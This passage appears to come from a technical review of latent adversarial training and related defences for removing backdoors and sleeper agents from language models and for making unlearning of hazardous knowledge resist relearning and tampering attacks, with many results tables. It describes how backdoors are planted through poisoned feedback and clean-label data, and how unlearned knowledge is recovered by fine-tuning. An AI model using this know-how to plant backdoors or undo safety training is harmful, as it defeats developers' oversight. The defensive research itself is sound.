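One way around this is to plant another trojan and check whether training removes it. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2026) uses planted backdoors to decide when to stop applying a related method. That method removed an insecure-code backdoor from two models, but the paper does not compare it with LAT. Removing the planted trojan does not guarantee that the attacker's is gone, since the attacker's may be more deeply embedded.

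### Five models poisoned through human feedback

Sheshadri and colleagues gave the adversary a target and worked with five chat models that Javier Rando and others had backdoored for a public competition to find the triggers. The models had been trained on human feedback, in which people compare replies and the model learns to write the kind they prefer. The poisoned feedback rewarded harmful replies whenever a certain string appeared in the prompt. As a result, the models mostly respond safely unless the string is present, in which case they help with harmful requests.

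The defender in this experiment doesn't know the trigger string and has no examples of the replies it produces, so Sheshadri and colleagues used a separate collection of harmful and harmless replies. They compared plain DPO with the LAT version of DPO, whose adversary pushes the model towards the harmful reply in each pair. They also repeated both methods after adding approximate triggers, reconstructed by a team in the competition, to the training prompts. This imitates a developer whose red team has partly worked out the trigger.

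A reward model from the competition scored the replies, giving safer ones higher scores. The table gives the average score for four of the models when the true trigger was present.

| Model | Original | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO, approximate trigger | DPO with LAT, approximate trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | −4.18 | 3.75 |
| B | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 0.59 | 3.38 |
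| C | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | −4.04 | 0.69 |
| D | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | −4.41 | 2.97 |

Plain DPO leaves all four backdoors working, although the one in model B is much weaker. On the fifth model, it makes the backdoor slightly stronger, with a score of −12.7 whether or not training includes approximate triggers. Adding LAT raises every score in the table by 2.8 to 11.4 points over DPO alone. With an approximate trigger, it brings the fifth model to 2.4. Both methods train on the same data, so the adversary accounts for the difference.

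Adding approximate triggers to the training data helps LAT a little on every model in the table. It helps plain DPO substantially on model A but hardly at all on C and D. This suggests that a rough guess at the trigger is a poor substitute for a latent adversary, but is still worth including when available.

#### How much of the backdoor is left

If a backdoor were completely gone, adding the trigger would make no difference. After DPO with LAT, models A, B and D score between 3.9 and 4.3 without the trigger, and adding it still lowers their scores by 1.1 to 1.7 points. The trigger affects model C most, lowering its score from 3.95 to almost exactly zero. An average of zero could mean that most replies are mediocre or that some are safe and others harmful, and a developer would need to read the replies to find out which.

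When the training data includes approximate triggers, the gap shrinks to 0.3 points on models A and B and 0.8 on D, but remains at 3.4 on C. Sheshadri and colleagues describe the removal as successful in all cases. That description is fair in comparison with plain DPO, but the trigger still has a large effect on model C.

Adding LAT to DPO had mostly small side effects. Without the trigger, the models usually scored slightly lower after DPO with LAT than after plain DPO, but higher than before either treatment. In most runs, MMLU scores were less than one percentage point below those for plain DPO. The exception was model D with approximate triggers, which scored 44.1% instead of 46.4%.

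### Does this solve the sleeper-agent problem?

Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that targeted LAT can greatly weaken a backdoor when the defender doesn't know the trigger but does know roughly what the bad behaviour is. This is narrower than their own statement that the results suggest LAT is "a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem".

That second condition is easy to meet for a backdoor that switches off refusals, because any developer can find examples of harmful compliance. It is harder to meet for a backdoor with an unusual purpose, such as inserting a particular web address into replies, because an adversary that pushes towards general harmfulness may never produce the relevant internal state. Untargeted LAT doesn't need examples, but it produced the mixed results described above on chat models.

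The triggers were also short, fixed strings. An adversary that perturbs hidden activations doesn't use the trigger, so the trigger's exact wording may not matter much. But a sleeper agent that responds to the year has to infer the year, possibly from scattered clues, and may represent it differently from a keyword. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) describes a similar shift among attackers, from rare or misspelled words to triggers based on context, sentence structure and writing style.

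None of the five models was one of Hubinger's sleeper agents or a reconstruction of one, and no other group appears to have published a retest of these results. The most relevant evidence on sleeper agents comes from a closely related method.

### One perturbation shared by every prompt

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) published the method, BEEAR (backdoor embedding entrapment and adversarial removal), a month before Sheshadri's paper. Despite the word "embedding" in its name, BEEAR perturbs the residual stream in the middle of the network, usually at layer 9 of 32, so it is a form of targeted LAT.

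Zeng and colleagues had compared the activations of several backdoored models on prompts with and without the trigger. In each model, the trigger shifted the activations in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt was about. If that holds in general, the adversary doesn't need a new perturbation for every example. It can search for one that produces bad behaviour on many prompts at once:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\,\tilde y_i\big) - L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\,y_i\big)\Big]$$

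The first loss draws the model towards the unwanted reply ỹ, and the second pushes it away from the safe reply y. The perturbation δ is the same for every prompt, so it has no subscript. The adversary adds the five vectors of δ at the last five token positions. The published algorithm sets no perturbation budget. Having to use one perturbation for 150 prompts probably limits the adversary instead, since a shift that exploits a peculiarity of one prompt won't help with the others.

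The weight update then trains the model to give the safe reply with δ in place and to keep answering ordinary questions well without it. For backdoors that switch off refusals, the unwanted reply in training was the word "Sure", so the defender needs no harmful text beyond the requests.

#### Results on eight backdoored models

Zeng and colleagues tested eight models with seven billion parameters each. For the first three rows, GPT-4 judged whether replies to harmful requests were fully harmful, and for the last row, a code-analysis tool checked for vulnerabilities.

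| Backdoored models | Attack success with trigger, before | After BEEAR |
|---|---|---|
| Four chat models with a trigger of 2 or 12 tokens | 76–83% | 4–8% |
| One chat model with a trigger of 60 tokens | 82% | 0% |
| Two models poisoned through human feedback | 92–95% | 0.8% |
| One coding sleeper agent that responds to the year | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks |

Scores on MT-Bench, the test of written replies, rose for every model, partly because the backdoors had damaged the models. One scored 3.62 before the defence, compared with 6.37 for the model the attacker had started from. MT-Bench was the only measure of usefulness, and Zeng and colleagues list this as a limitation because the test mostly rewards style.

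They also tried searching for the trigger as a text string. When they gave the search the trigger's true length and position, it removed the backdoor about as well as BEEAR, but took 22.7 hours compared with BEEAR's 0.1. When the real trigger was at the start of the prompt and the search added its string at the end, the attack still succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 7.5% after BEEAR. This is good evidence for the main argument for latent adversaries, because a wrong guess about the trigger's form made the text search much less effective but made little difference to the latent one.

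The two models poisoned through feedback have triggers that are also among the five Sheshadri and colleagues used. After BEEAR, adding the trigger changed these models' reward by less than 0.1 points, a much smaller gap than DPO with LAT left on any model in the earlier table. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different training data and their measurements of the original models differ, but it suggests trying a shared perturbation against backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues speculated that such perturbations might better target the main mechanism behind a bad behaviour.

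The lack of failures in the sleeper-agent test is weaker evidence than it seems. With only 17 tasks, a true failure rate of up to about 16% would still produce no failures at least one time in twenty. The defenders also had unusually good information, because their 1,000 examples of unwanted behaviour came from a held-out part of the unsafe-code dataset they had used to plant the backdoor. A developer who suspected a backdoor would have to guess what kind of vulnerable code the model writes.

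### Later tests on subtler backdoors

Other researchers have since used BEEAR as a baseline, and it has done much worse in several of their tests. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) applied it to five backdoors, four in Llama-3.1-8B and a coding sleeper agent in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The last column shows results for the paper's own method, which uses reinforcement learning to get the poisoned model to state its trigger, then trains it to behave well when the stated triggers appear.

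| What the trigger does | No defence | BEEAR | Training on stated triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches off refusals | 79.4% | 18.2% | 4.7% |
| Makes the model ignore a rule to stay on one topic | 85.4% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Switches off refusals, planted with harmless-looking data | 67.3% | 42.0% | 5.1% |
| Makes the model write gibberish | 100% | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Makes the model write insecure code | 53.6% | 48.2% | 0.0% |

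BEEAR came closest to eliminating the two backdoors where it also did the most damage to the model's usefulness. After it removed the topic backdoor, the model's score on XSTest, which tests whether a model avoids needless refusals, fell from 69.6% to 10.8%. After it removed the gibberish backdoor, the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 39.7% to 11.9%.

On the sleeper agent, BEEAR barely helped, and the rate of insecure code without the trigger rose from 17.3% to 24.6%. This contradicts the result of Zeng and colleagues on the same type of backdoor. The two tests used different coding models and tasks, and BEEAR was a baseline in the second, so less careful tuning may explain some of the difference. At the least, Zeng and colleagues' result of zero doesn't carry over reliably to another model.

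Training on stated triggers works better here because the triggers are easy to state. All five were fixed strings, and the reinforcement learning rewards short guesses, with the reward dropping steeply beyond 20 tokens. A trigger that was a writing style or a type of situation would be much harder to recover this way. Scoring the guesses also requires knowing what the backdoor does, so the method shares the main limitation of targeted LAT.

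#### Poisoned data with correct labels

The third backdoor in that table is clean-label, meaning that the poisoned examples have correct answers. In ordinary, or dirty-label, poisoning, the examples containing the trigger have wrong or harmful answers, which someone inspecting the data might notice. Here the attacker added a trigger phrase to harmless questions and paired them with helpful, enthusiastic answers. The model learned to respond to the phrase with agreement, and did so for harmful requests as well.

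*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) compares dirty-label and clean-label backdoors on news classification, film reviews and the LLM-LAT dataset, with triggers based on rare words, phrases and style. Without a defence, the backdoors worked in more than 90% of cases. BEEAR cut the success rate of dirty-label backdoors to between 5% and 20%, but clean-label backdoors still succeeded in 62% to 93% of cases. Another defence, CROW, had almost the same results, so the problem isn't specific to BEEAR.

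In these tests, how the attacker labelled the poisoned data mattered much more than the form of the trigger. This changes the caveat about fixed strings, because a latent adversary may work fairly well against a style-based trigger yet fail against an ordinary phrase that the attacker planted with correct labels. Casper and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues did not test clean-label backdoors of this kind, so their results give no reason to expect LAT to remove one.

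Attackers can also design a backdoor to survive this type of defence. Zeng and colleagues suggested that a backdoor whose triggers move the activations along less uniform paths might escape BEEAR, though they doubted that it would work reliably. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that EmbedX, a later attack that plants its backdoor in the embedding layer, significantly weakens BEEAR.

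### Removed or only suppressed

These tests of LAT and BEEAR all used models with fewer than ten billion parameters. Researchers have rebuilt sleeper agents in the larger Llama-3.3-70B and in Llama-3.1-8B, but tested other kinds of training. Their Alignment Forum post, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, reports that fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers failed to remove the backdoor from some of the 70B models. Training the same models to talk like a pirate, which has nothing to do with the backdoor, did stop it. In one version of the 8B model, neither kind of training worked, even with very high learning rates and updates to all the weights.

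If training a model to talk like a pirate can stop a backdoor, a defence may work partly by disturbing the model in general, which is a reason to compare LAT with unrelated training of similar strength. The pirate training also seems only to have suppressed the backdoor, which came back when the researchers trained the models to stop talking like pirates. Neither Sheshadri and colleagues nor Zeng and colleagues tested whether further training would bring back the backdoors in their repaired models, so it remains unknown whether LAT removes a backdoor or only suppresses it.

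## Unlearning knowledge so that it is harder to recover

A model that answers virology questions badly after unlearning may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have it and fail to use it. An ordinary test can't distinguish these cases, but a little retraining can. During training, LAT uses an adversary to try to restore the knowledge, which is supposed to make the model more likely to lose it.

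### Why an adversary might make unlearning deeper

Most unlearning losses look only at what the model produces, or at its activations in one layer. Once these look right the loss is small and training has little left to correct, even if the knowledge is intact and something is merely blocking it. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), a common unlearning method, is a convenient example. For a piece of unwanted text y, its loss is

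$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right), \qquad r=\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)}{P_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)}$$

The ratio r is the probability that the trained model gives the text divided by the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives it, and β is a constant. An example's effect on the weights depends on the slope of the loss with respect to log r, which is 2r^β/(1 + r^β). With β = 1, the slope is 1 at the start of training, when r = 1, and falls to 0.02 when r reaches 0.01, so the example then has almost no effect.

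Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, add a latent adversary to this loss. It perturbs the trained model, but not the frozen copy, to make the unwanted text more likely. If it raises r from 0.01 to 0.5, the slope goes back up to 0.67, and the weight update now has to counter whatever route the perturbation used to reach the knowledge. If training closes enough of these routes, an adversary should eventually have little left to restore.

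LAT perturbs a model's activations, whereas an attacker who retrains the model changes its weights. But a weight change also perturbs activations. If a layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W, changing the weights by ΔW changes the output from Wh to Wh + ΔWh. This affects later layers exactly as if an adversary had added δ = ΔWh to the activations. A model that withholds the knowledge under every perturbation within the budget should therefore also withhold it after a small enough weight change at that layer. But retraining changes many layers and its effects accumulate, so an attacker who trains for long enough will exceed the budget. LAT can therefore reasonably be expected only to make recovery take longer.

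### Harry Potter under five kinds of question

Sheshadri and colleagues first tried to make Llama-2-7B-chat forget the Harry Potter books. They started from "Who's Harry Potter" (WHP), a 2023 method by Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich that replaces distinctive names and details in the books with generic ones, then fine-tunes the model on the rewritten text. Sheshadri's group added an "away" term that makes the original text less likely, and called this the contrastive version. In the LAT runs, the adversary perturbed the activations to make the model predict the original text well.

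GPT-4 then graded the models' continuations of prompts related to the books from 0 to 3. A continuation that revealed a name or detail unique to Harry Potter counted as 1, one with typical themes such as wizards counted as 0.2, and anything weaker counted as 0. The familiarity score is the average of these values. Besides the plain prompts, the tests used Spanish translations, a jailbreak prompt that asked for help with fading childhood memories, a three-paragraph summary of the series, and the first ten lines of the first book.

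| Test | Original model | WHP | Contrastive WHP | Contrastive WHP with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | 0.533 | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.027 |
| Spanish | 0.683 | 0.040 | 0.038 | 0.012 |
| Jailbreak prompt | 0.463 | 0.059 | 0.066 | 0.034 |
| Summary supplied | 0.575 | 0.071 | 0.116 | 0.039 |
| Opening lines supplied | 0.705 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.028 |
| MMLU | 0.467 | 0.463 | 0.456 | 0.439 |

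WHP alone, without any adversary, reduces familiarity by at least 87% on every test. Adding LAT removes about two-thirds of the familiarity left by the contrastive version of WHP on the Spanish and summary tests, and about half on the jailbreak test. On the test that supplies the opening lines, the difference is well within the variation between runs. The summary result slightly overstates LAT's benefit, because the contrastive version left more familiarity on that test than plain WHP did.

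LAT lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points compared with the contrastive version and by 2.8 compared with the original model. That is a noticeable loss for a further reduction in familiarity, which was already below 0.12 everywhere. In the variant with LoRA and whitened perturbations, LAT no longer lowered the MMLU score, but its advantage on familiarity nearly vanished, with scores on plain prompts of 0.050 with LAT and 0.058 without it.

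All five tests change only the prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues did not retrain the Harry Potter models, so these results show only how hard it is to extract knowledge of the books by prompting. Determining whether the models still contain that knowledge requires a different experiment.

### Biology and cyber knowledge in Zephyr-7B

That experiment used Zephyr-7B and the biology and cybersecurity text collections that accompany WMDP. Sheshadri and colleagues tried gradient ascent and RMU, each with and without LAT, and repeated every run with three random seeds. They trained the models on documents but tested them on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, so a lower score means that the unlearning carried over to a different kind of task.

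Before any attempt to recover the knowledge, LAT improved all the unlearning scores. The original model scored 0.625 on biology. Gradient ascent lowered this to 0.374 without LAT and 0.269 with it. RMU lowered it to 0.319 without LAT and 0.250 with it, the score expected from guessing. On cyber, LAT barely improved the gradient ascent score, from 0.301 to 0.296, and lowered the RMU score from 0.284 to 0.244.

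Adding LAT to RMU lowered scores by 1.2 points on MMLU and 2.1 on AGIEval, a benchmark built from human entrance and licensing exams. Adding it to gradient ascent raised MMLU from 0.480 to 0.566. It would be surprising if adversarial training alone preserved general ability this well. The paper describes extra fine-tuning on Alpaca as part of the LAT version. If the plain gradient-ascent runs did not include it, the Alpaca data may explain much of the improvement.

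### Recovering the knowledge from two examples

For the relearning attack, Sheshadri and colleagues repeatedly trained the model on the same two random examples from the text it was supposed to forget. They tested it after 5, 10 and 20 steps and reported the highest score.

They summarised the damage as the share of the gap that relearning closed. If s₀ is the original model's score, s₁ the score after unlearning and s₂ the score after relearning, then

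$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{s_2 - s_1}{s_0 - s_1}$$

On average, relearning closed 74.7% of the gap without LAT and 59.9% with it. Sheshadri and colleagues take this as evidence that LAT makes models more resistant to relearning. The individual results are less favourable to LAT.

For RMU on cyber, the original score was 0.432. Without LAT, relearning raised the score from 0.284 to 0.350, closing 45% of the gap to the original score (0.066/0.148). With LAT, relearning raised it from 0.244 to 0.310, closing 35% of the gap (0.066/0.188). The attacker regained 6.6 points in both cases, so the share was smaller with LAT only because the gap was larger.

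The result for gradient ascent on biology is odder, because the model trained with LAT regained more points through relearning but a much smaller share of what it had lost. Without LAT, the score rose from 0.374 to 0.630, slightly above the original 0.625, so the model regained 25.6 points, or 102% of the 25.1 it had lost. With LAT, the score rose from 0.269 to 0.554, so the model regained 28.5 points, or 80% of the 35.6 it had lost.

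| Subject and method | After unlearning | After relearning | Points regained | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, gradient ascent | 0.374 | 0.630 | 25.6 | 102% |
| Biology, gradient ascent with LAT | 0.269 | 0.554 | 28.5 | 80% |
| Biology, RMU | 0.319 | 0.503 | 18.4 | 60% |
| Biology, RMU with LAT | 0.250 | 0.430 | 18.0 | 48% |
| Cyber, gradient ascent | 0.301 | 0.422 | 12.1 | 92% |
| Cyber, gradient ascent with LAT | 0.296 | 0.400 | 10.4 | 76% |
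| Cyber, RMU | 0.284 | 0.350 | 6.6 | 45% |
| Cyber, RMU with LAT | 0.244 | 0.310 | 6.6 | 35% |

Averaged over the four comparisons, relearning added 15.7 points without LAT and 15.9 with it. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that LAT lowered the starting point, but very little that it slowed the recovery.

The biology model without LAT had already regained everything it could, so its 25.6 points may understate how fast it was recovering. A multiple-choice score also can't fall much below 25%, however much the model has forgotten, so two models that both score at the level of guessing may differ in ways the test can't measure. The two gradient ascent models on cyber are the only pair that started level, so they give the cleanest comparison of speed. The LAT model regained slightly less, but the difference of 1.7 points is smaller than the standard error of its starting score.

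Sheshadri and colleagues also state that LAT makes relearning less sample-efficient, so an attacker would need more examples. However, their attack always used two examples, and they report only the best of three checkpoints. Showing a change in sample efficiency would require scores for different numbers of examples.

An attacker cares about the final score, which was lower with LAT in all four cases, by 2.2 to 7.6 points. A developer already planning to use RMU gets some benefit from adding LAT. With three seeds, the size of that benefit is uncertain, particularly for RMU on biology, where the 7.3-point difference is about as large as the standard error of each score.

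The attack also bears on the hypothesis that LAT removes the circuitry behind a capability. Two documents can't contain the answers to hundreds of varied biology questions, so most of the regained answers must have been in the model all along. Even for the model unlearned by gradient ascent with LAT, the attack raised the biology score from the level of guessing to 0.554, so at least in this experiment, much of the knowledge was hidden but still in the model.

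### Latent adversaries in other unlearning methods

Yuan and colleagues built their version in August 2024, a month after Sheshadri's paper. They perturbed the residual stream at layer 4, with six inner steps, and applied the adversary to gradient ascent as well as NPO. They tested it on RWKU, a benchmark in which models must forget real people such as the novelist Stephen King. RWKU measures how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones, on questions about the target and about neighbouring topics that the model should still know.

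| Model | Training | Target (lower is better) | Neighbouring topics (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| | Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 79.8 |
| | Gradient ascent with adversary | 57.2 | 74.0 |
| | NPO | 40.3 | 75.1 |
| | NPO with adversary | 15.5 | 63.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 66.2 | 72.0 |
| | Gradient ascent | 52.4 | 41.4 |
| | Gradient ascent with adversary | 30.2 | 24.3 |
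| | NPO | 38.3 | 66.7 |
| | NPO with adversary | 18.7 | 58.6 |

Adding the adversary to NPO more than halves the target knowledge that remains on both models. It also removes some neighbouring knowledge, and with gradient ascent, Llama-3.1 lost two-thirds of its original score on neighbouring topics. That model's score for general factual knowledge also fell, from 48.7 to 28.8, so the paper's claim of almost no effect on general capabilities doesn't hold for every run. Adding an ordinary training loss on text to be kept improves the trade-off. With this loss, the adversary lowered NPO's target score on Llama-3 from 46.3 to 21.4, while the score for neighbouring knowledge fell only from 76.5 to 70.5.

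Yuan and colleagues searched for strings that bring back the forgotten answers when an attacker adds them to a question. These strings restored nearly twice as much in models trained without the latent adversary as in models trained with it. Strings optimised on the original model worked about as well as strings optimised on the unlearned one, which matters for a developer who keeps the unlearned model private but once released an earlier version. The attack uses prompts, so it doesn't test whether the models resist relearning.

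Two of their side experiments help with choosing the layer to perturb and the number of inner steps. Perturbing a shallow layer worked best, perturbing the embeddings did nothing, and the benefit faded in deeper layers. This result comes from a single unlearned model, and it differs from the Qwen3-8B comparison for jailbreaks, which favoured the middle of the network. Too many inner steps were as harmful as too few. Even with zero steps, when the perturbation is only a small random vector, the model forgot more than with no perturbation, so some of the improvement doesn't depend on optimising the perturbation.

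Unlearning can make a model unreliable on subjects it was supposed to retain. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) adds random noise to the latent space to keep this remaining knowledge stable. The method is not a defence against relearning.

### A test that can measure the slowdown

Tian and Zhou report the relearning curve missing from the 2024 experiments in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation* (AAAI 2026). Their method, ALMPU, extends RMU by perturbing selected attention heads, the components that copy information between token positions.

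It first finds the heads that matter most for the unwanted knowledge. To do this, it freezes the model and learns multipliers on the output of each head that make the model better at predicting the text to be forgotten. A penalty keeps most multipliers close to their starting value, and the heads whose multipliers change most become the targets. Training then alternates between updating the weights with the RMU loss and, with the weights frozen, searching for perturbations to the target heads that restore the original model's predictions on the unwanted text.

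Tian and Zhou trained Zephyr-7B to unlearn biology, then fine-tuned each resulting model on 5 to 50 examples from the unlearned text. The table gives the WMDP biology scores after fine-tuning, in percent. Zephyr-7B scored 64.6 before unlearning.

| Method | 0 examples | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 27.9 | 53.5 | 60.8 | 61.7 | 62.5 | 63.6 |
| Gradient ascent with perturbations | 31.6 | 44.7 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 62.6 |
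| NPO | 30.0 | 47.5 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 61.5 | 64.0 |
| RMU | 29.1 | 40.8 | 48.4 | 61.8 | 62.1 | 63.9 |
| ALMPU | 29.9 | 29.1 | 33.3 | 45.4 | 47.3 | 57.8 |

RMU and ALMPU start less than a point apart, so comparing them avoids the problem with the gap-closed averages. After ten examples, relearning had closed 54% of the gap for RMU and 10% for ALMPU. ALMPU lost as much after about 30 examples as RMU did after 10. That is a real delay, but a small obstacle to somebody who can collect 50 documents, because relearning had closed 80% of ALMPU's gap by then. Adding perturbations at all layers to gradient ascent helped noticeably at 5 and 10 examples but made little difference after 20.

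ALMPU's advantage over plain RMU appears only when the model relearns from text on the forgotten subject. When Tian and Zhou fine-tuned on up to 500 passages of unrelated encyclopaedia text, plain RMU held up as well as ALMPU, with final scores of 31.5 and 31.9. NPO's score rose to 60.2, so the unrelated text undid most of its unlearning.

Choosing the heads carefully mainly preserves the initial unlearning. Perturbing every head in the layer gave slightly better resistance after 50 examples (56.9 against 57.8), but the score before those examples was worse (36.1 against 29.9).

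It is less clear why ALMPU works. The paper gives the same reasoning as for LAT, that the model has to find a form of unlearning that survives every perturbation within a ball. But the published algorithm computes the weight update without the perturbations, so if it were followed literally, they could not influence the weights, and the result would be the same as plain RMU. Either the code differs from the description or something else produces the delay. The results also lack error bars and any test of general ability such as MMLU, so a developer would want to reproduce them before relying on the method.

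### Perturbing the weights instead

Since relearning changes the weights, several groups have moved the adversary there. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) treats relearning as the inner step of the optimisation. If L is the unlearning loss, which is small when the model has forgotten, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\Delta\|\le\rho} L(\theta+\Delta)$$

Here Δ is a change to the weights and ρ limits its size. Searching for the worst Δ at every update would take too much computation, so the paper uses sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which needs only a single gradient. For small changes, L(θ + Δ) is roughly L(θ) + g·Δ, where g is the gradient of the loss. The worst Δ of length ρ points along g, which gives

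$$\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\rho} L(\theta+\Delta) \approx L(\theta) + \rho\,\|g\|_2$$

Training therefore favours weights in flat regions of the loss. An attacker who updates these weights in small steps makes slow progress and has to change them more to recover the knowledge.

*Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) combines this gradient penalty with a latent adversary. The adversary attacks a probe, a small classifier that learns to tell harmful internal representations from harmless ones even under worst-case perturbations. Unlearning then moves the representations of unwanted text into the region that the probe classifies as harmless. The combination is appealing because the probe is aimed at attacks through prompts and the flat loss at retraining.

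Two other approaches change what unlearning does to the model and need no adversary. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues from two theorems that an attacker can most easily undo changes along the dominant directions of the representations, the ones along which activations vary most. Its method removes those directions from both the current and the target activations before computing a loss such as RMU's, so that unlearning mostly changes the minor directions. This may help explain why an attacker can undo so much of ordinary RMU with two examples. RMU moves the activations for all the unwanted text towards the same vector, so an attacker who learns to reverse that shift on one document has probably reversed much of it on the others.

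Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, address the same weakness differently. They suspect that fine-tuning adds shallow circuits that suppress particular responses in particular contexts, and they try to create several of them. If the unwanted material is split into three parts, the first stage unlearns part one while preserving the other two, the second unlearns parts one and two while preserving the third, and the last unlearns all three. An attacker who retrains the model on a few examples then disables some of these circuits but should leave others working. Layering made several unlearning methods more resistant to relearning. Layered unlearning builds on the suppression that LAT was meant to get beyond, though one of the paper's four authors, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, also advised the LAT experiments.

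An unlearning method can resist prompt-based attacks and still be vulnerable to retraining. On a benchmark of facts about fictional authors, the unlearning method *BLADE* (August 2026) performed well against paraphrased questions, jailbreaks, optimised strings and attempts to detect the forgotten data. Its performance fell when an attacker could fine-tune on the original data.

The clearest way to judge unlearning is to compare the model with one that never saw the material. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) does this for models that keep knowledge of a subject in a separate "sink" that the developer can switch off. With the Harry Potter sink off, the model relearned the books at the same pace as a model retrained without them. Sheshadri's experiments did not include this comparison, so they cannot separate recovery of old knowledge from ordinary learning.

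## Independent tests of unlearned models under prompts and fine-tuning

Two studies tested unlearning with LAT against many more attacks than Sheshadri and colleagues had tried. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared eight unlearning methods on one chat model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models from scratch on data without the dangerous material and compared them with models defended by circuit breaking, with and without LAT.

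Neither study is fully independent of the original work, because Stephen Casper worked on both studies and on both 2024 LAT papers. Two more of Che's co-authors, Aidan Ewart and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, had also worked on LAT. These researchers knew how to run the method and had no obvious reason to make it look bad, so their unfavourable results deserve some weight.

### Eight methods and eleven attacks

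Che and colleagues tried to remove dual-use biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With each method, they trained the model to forget 1,600 passages from the WMDP papers and retain up to 1,600 encyclopaedia passages, and they saved eight checkpoints. Adding one published model brought the total to 65.

Three of the methods were RMU, RMU with LAT, and circuit breaking. The other five were:

- **Gradient difference**, which raises the loss on unwanted text and lowers it on other text.
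- **ELM**, which trains the model to write as if it did not know the subject.
- **RepNoise**, which makes activations on harmful text resemble random noise.
- **PB&J**, which projects the activations in a way that hurts performance on the unwanted text and little else.
- **TAR**, which trains the model against a simulated attacker who fine-tunes it for a few steps.

The five prompt attacks were GCG, AutoPrompt, PAIR, a hand-written prompt, and BEAST, which searches for attack strings without gradients. Of the six tampering attacks, one perturbed the embeddings, one perturbed the activations at layer 5, and one pruned 15% of the weights. The other three fine-tuned the model, using LoRA on encyclopaedia text, LoRA on biology papers, or full updates on biology papers.

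Each attack had to use the same string, perturbation or weight change on every question, because an attack fitted to a single question could force the model to pick the right letter whether or not it knew the answer.

#### The unlearning score

Che and colleagues subtract lost usefulness from the drop in biology accuracy:

$$S = \frac{(W_0 - W_1) - (U_0 - U_1)}{W_0 - 0.25}$$

W is accuracy on WMDP biology and U is usefulness, with subscripts 0 and 1 for the model before and after unlearning. Usefulness is a weighted average of MMLU (25%), AGIEval (25%) and MT-Bench (50%), which is the only one of the three that tests fluent writing. The denominator is the largest useful drop in biology accuracy, from the original model's accuracy to that of random guessing. The original model scores 0, and a model reduced to guessing on biology with no loss of usefulness scores 1.

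For RMU, biology accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.26 and usefulness from about 0.65 to 0.59, so S = (0.44 − 0.06)/0.45 = 0.84. For RMU with LAT, biology accuracy fell by 0.38 and usefulness by 0.05, so S = (0.38 − 0.05)/0.45 = 0.73. The LAT model kept slightly more of its usefulness, so its lower score comes entirely from weaker unlearning.

The next table shows the checkpoint with the highest unlearning score for each method. The second, third and fourth columns give accuracy on WMDP biology, where lower is better.

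| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
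| RMU with LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

RMU with LAT did worse than plain RMU before any attack, under the best prompt attack, and under the best tampering attack. Under the best prompt attack, it had the highest (worst) accuracy of all eight methods, although resistance to unfamiliar prompts is a main reason for using LAT.

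The unlearning score ignores attacks, so it can mislead a developer who plans to release a model's weights. Circuit breaking has the best score, but tampering brought its biology accuracy back up to 0.66. Plain RMU had the lowest accuracy after tampering, 0.57, among the models that could still write fluently.

#### How little fine-tuning it took

All the fluent models regained more than 30 points under the best tampering attack. Che and colleagues conclude that an attacker can undo current unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning. They say all their fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but they also list runs of 25 and 50 steps on 400 examples.

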